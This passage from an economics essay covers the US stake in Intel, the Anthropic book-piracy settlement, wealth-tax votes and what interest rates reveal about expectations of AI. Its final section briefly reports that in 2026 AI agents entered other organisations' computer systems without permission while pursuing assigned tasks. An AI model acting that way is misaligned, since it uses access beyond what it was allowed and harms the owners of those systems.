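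Whether Intel's shareholders lost anything when the government took its stake depends on whether the company would have received its grants anyway. According to *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), Intel received $5.7 billion at once, and the government dropped the construction and production targets attached to that money. Another $3.2 billion depends on work for a military programme. If Intel would have met the targets and received the grants anyway, its shareholders gave up almost a tenth of the company for faster payment on easier terms. If the government could lawfully have withheld the money, Intel sold new shares at $20.47 each to a buyer with unusual bargaining power.

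The share price had roughly tripled to $62.54 by 1 December 2026, which made the government's holding worth $27.1 billion. The other shareholders gained too, but that doesn't show whether their board had a free choice.

The agreement generally obliges the government to vote as Intel's board recommends, so it is formally a passive owner, though it may have more influence in practice. Intel sold $20 billion of new shares in August 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971* cites a report that the commerce secretary approved the plan after Tan contacted him. The government bought none of the new shares, so the sale alone would have reduced a 9.9% stake to about 9.4%.

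The US government's stake in Intel is the largest of many such holdings. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size* cites a July 2026 *Fortune* count of 32 positions across four federal agencies. Only one of these agencies, which holds six of the positions, has clear legal authority to own shares, and nobody keeps a single list of them all. The government also let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

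These deals resemble the selective protection that Haber, Razo and Maurer found in Mexico, because a company's terms depend on its relations with the people in power. But the American government still wanted something it could not produce itself. It took a stake in Intel while paying the company to build factories, and would have gained little from driving away the people who knew how to run them. The stakes also pay citizens nothing, unlike the sovereign wealth funds that some writers propose for sharing AI's income.

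### Who owns the data that trains AI

AI companies have used things that other people claim to own. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, point out that AI makes some resources valuable before anyone has settled who owns them, such as the online writing that companies use to train AI and the city streets that self-driving cars need. They expect conflicts over such resources and think courts and regulators will have to define the rights more clearly. This resembles Umbeck's account of the gold camps, where miners began to mark out claims only after unclaimed gold land had become scarce.

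The largest settlement so far concerns books. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and had also bought and scanned printed ones. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission from authors, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

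The authors had a strong position because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies. The maximum for 480,000 works would have been $72 billion, enough to threaten the company's survival. The settlement covered only books whose owners had registered their copyright in time, so many other writers received nothing. It paid for past copying and gave authors no share of the models' future revenue.

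The case is good evidence that a court can still make a rich AI company pay people with far less power. It also shows how much depends on how the law defines a right. If Anthropic had bought every book, Alsup's ruling would have let it train on them without paying the authors anything more, unless a higher court ruled differently.

### How voters treat large fortunes

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Real estate and some retirement savings were exempt. A health workers' union proposed the tax mainly to make up for federal cuts to health care, not to share the gains from AI, although many of those who would have paid it had made their fortunes in technology. The tax would have taken about as much as a diversified investor might expect to earn in a year.

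California voters rejected Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires, by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to the count in Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*. Only another popular vote can lift the ban. The union that backed the billionaire tax has said it will try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't replace the lost health funding.

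Billionaires spent $378 million against the tax, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires* reports that polls showed modest support for the tax earlier in the year, but that support fell during the campaign. The opponents' advertising may have caused the drop, but Governor Gavin Newsom and the largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, so the result doesn't show how much the spending influenced voters.

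Newsom's main argument against the tax was that billionaires would leave and stop paying income tax. CBS News cites a Stanford study which found that those who had already left, including Google's founders, had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30% of the wealth of California's billionaires. The study estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion, not the $100 billion its supporters expected. Acemoglu and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz, who supported the tax, replied that California had attracted more venture funding since the proposal appeared. Newsom's argument would be weaker against a national tax, because billionaires could not avoid it by moving to Florida.

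Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. Californians indefinitely extended higher rates on individual incomes above $371,000, Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters introduced a rate of 8.4% on such incomes. If AI shifted most income from wages to capital, taxes like these could apply to much of it without taxing wealth itself, but they would miss gains on shares that owners never sold.

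Two votes in Europe also went against taxes on large fortunes. In November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs. In October, France's National Assembly had voted 228 to 172 against a minimum tax of 2% a year on fortunes above €100 million. In an Ifop poll for the French Socialist Party that September, 86% of respondents had supported the tax. Almost none of them would have had to pay it, and they had not yet been through a campaign about its possible costs.

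A further problem with surveys about AI is that respondents have to imagine an economy they have never lived in. In August 2025 a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,446 American adults found that 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", but this doesn't show which remedy people would accept. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, 45% favoured a universal basic income of $1,000 a month and 54% opposed it. Most of those respondents had worked for a living or could expect to, and they might answer differently if they had no prospect of a wage.

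### What prices can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be more informative than survey answers. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that interest rates should rise if people expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and those who expect to be dead by then have even less, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract savings.

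A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation captures both effects:

**r = δ + γg + m.**

Here δ measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *m* is the yearly risk of extinction. Suppose δ is 1% and γ is 1. If people expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if they expect either 10% growth with no risk of extinction or 2% growth with an 8% yearly risk.

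High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe, but low rates are evidence that they expect neither. Chow and his coauthors drew that conclusion in 2023. Long-term American rates have risen since, though thirty-year inflation-protected government bonds still yielded only around 2.5% in late 2025. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates tended to fall around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. In their model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

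Fear of expropriation makes interest rates harder to interpret. If savers expect the government to seize all kinds of wealth, they will save less, and rates will rise. If they fear only for their shares, they may buy government bonds instead, which lowers the rate the government pays. Workers who expect to lose their wages may save more, which would push rates down while faster growth pushed them up.

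Share prices have the same problem. The formula for an insecure claim, with which this subject began, assumed that payments stay the same for ever. If they grow at a yearly rate *g* after the first year, the value becomes

**V = c(1−h)/(r − g + h + gh),**

where *c* is the first payment and *h* is the expropriation hazard. The table shows different expectations that all give a value of 100 when c = 5 and r = 7%.

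| Yearly expropriation hazard | Expected growth of payments | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100 |
| 2% | 4.2% | 100 |
| 5% | 7.6% | 100 |
| 10% | 13.9% | 100 |

Investors in the first row expect payments to grow slowly and the share to be completely safe. Those in the last row expect payments to grow very fast, but give the share only a 35% chance of surviving ten years. You can't tell from the price alone which group set it. Investors can therefore pay high prices for AI companies while having considerable fear for property rights, provided they expect large enough profits in the meantime.

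Prices also move a great deal for reasons unconnected with ownership. Intel's shares lost 56% of their value between 30 June and 1 December 2026, though its shareholders' legal rights barely changed. The Los Angeles Times column links the fall to a wider decline in technology stocks.

Expropriation is easier to study when a single event changes the security of one claim. Burford's shares, for example, fell after the YPF ruling, when little else was happening to the company. No comparable event could show what investors think will happen to all property once machines replace workers. Such fears may also affect prices less than their seriousness would justify, because an investor who correctly bet that courts would stop enforcing claims would need a court to make the loser pay. She could profit only by selling or borrowing, and spending the money before enforcement stopped.

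### Conduct while people are still needed

In 2026 AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. This is weak evidence about whether future systems would respect ownership, because the agents were pursuing tasks people had set them. They also had no property of their own to lose, so Assadi's argument about the fear of being next doesn't apply to them.

All governments still need people. The EU borrows for Ukraine against taxes that come largely from people's work. The American government needs Intel's engineers, and California's governor fears losing the income tax that pays for schools and hospitals. These governments' restraint could come from respect for property, which might outlast the need for workers, or from that need itself. Both explanations predict much the same conduct now, so that conduct can't show what governments would do if they no longer needed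 workers.

They would predict different conduct if some states came to depend much less than others on taxes from work and on human soldiers. Researchers could then compare how the two groups of states treated small shareholders, foreign creditors and citizens without property, and whether governments still obeyed courts that ruled against them. But by then, the people most at risk might already have lost the ability to respond to the results through strikes, votes or taxes.
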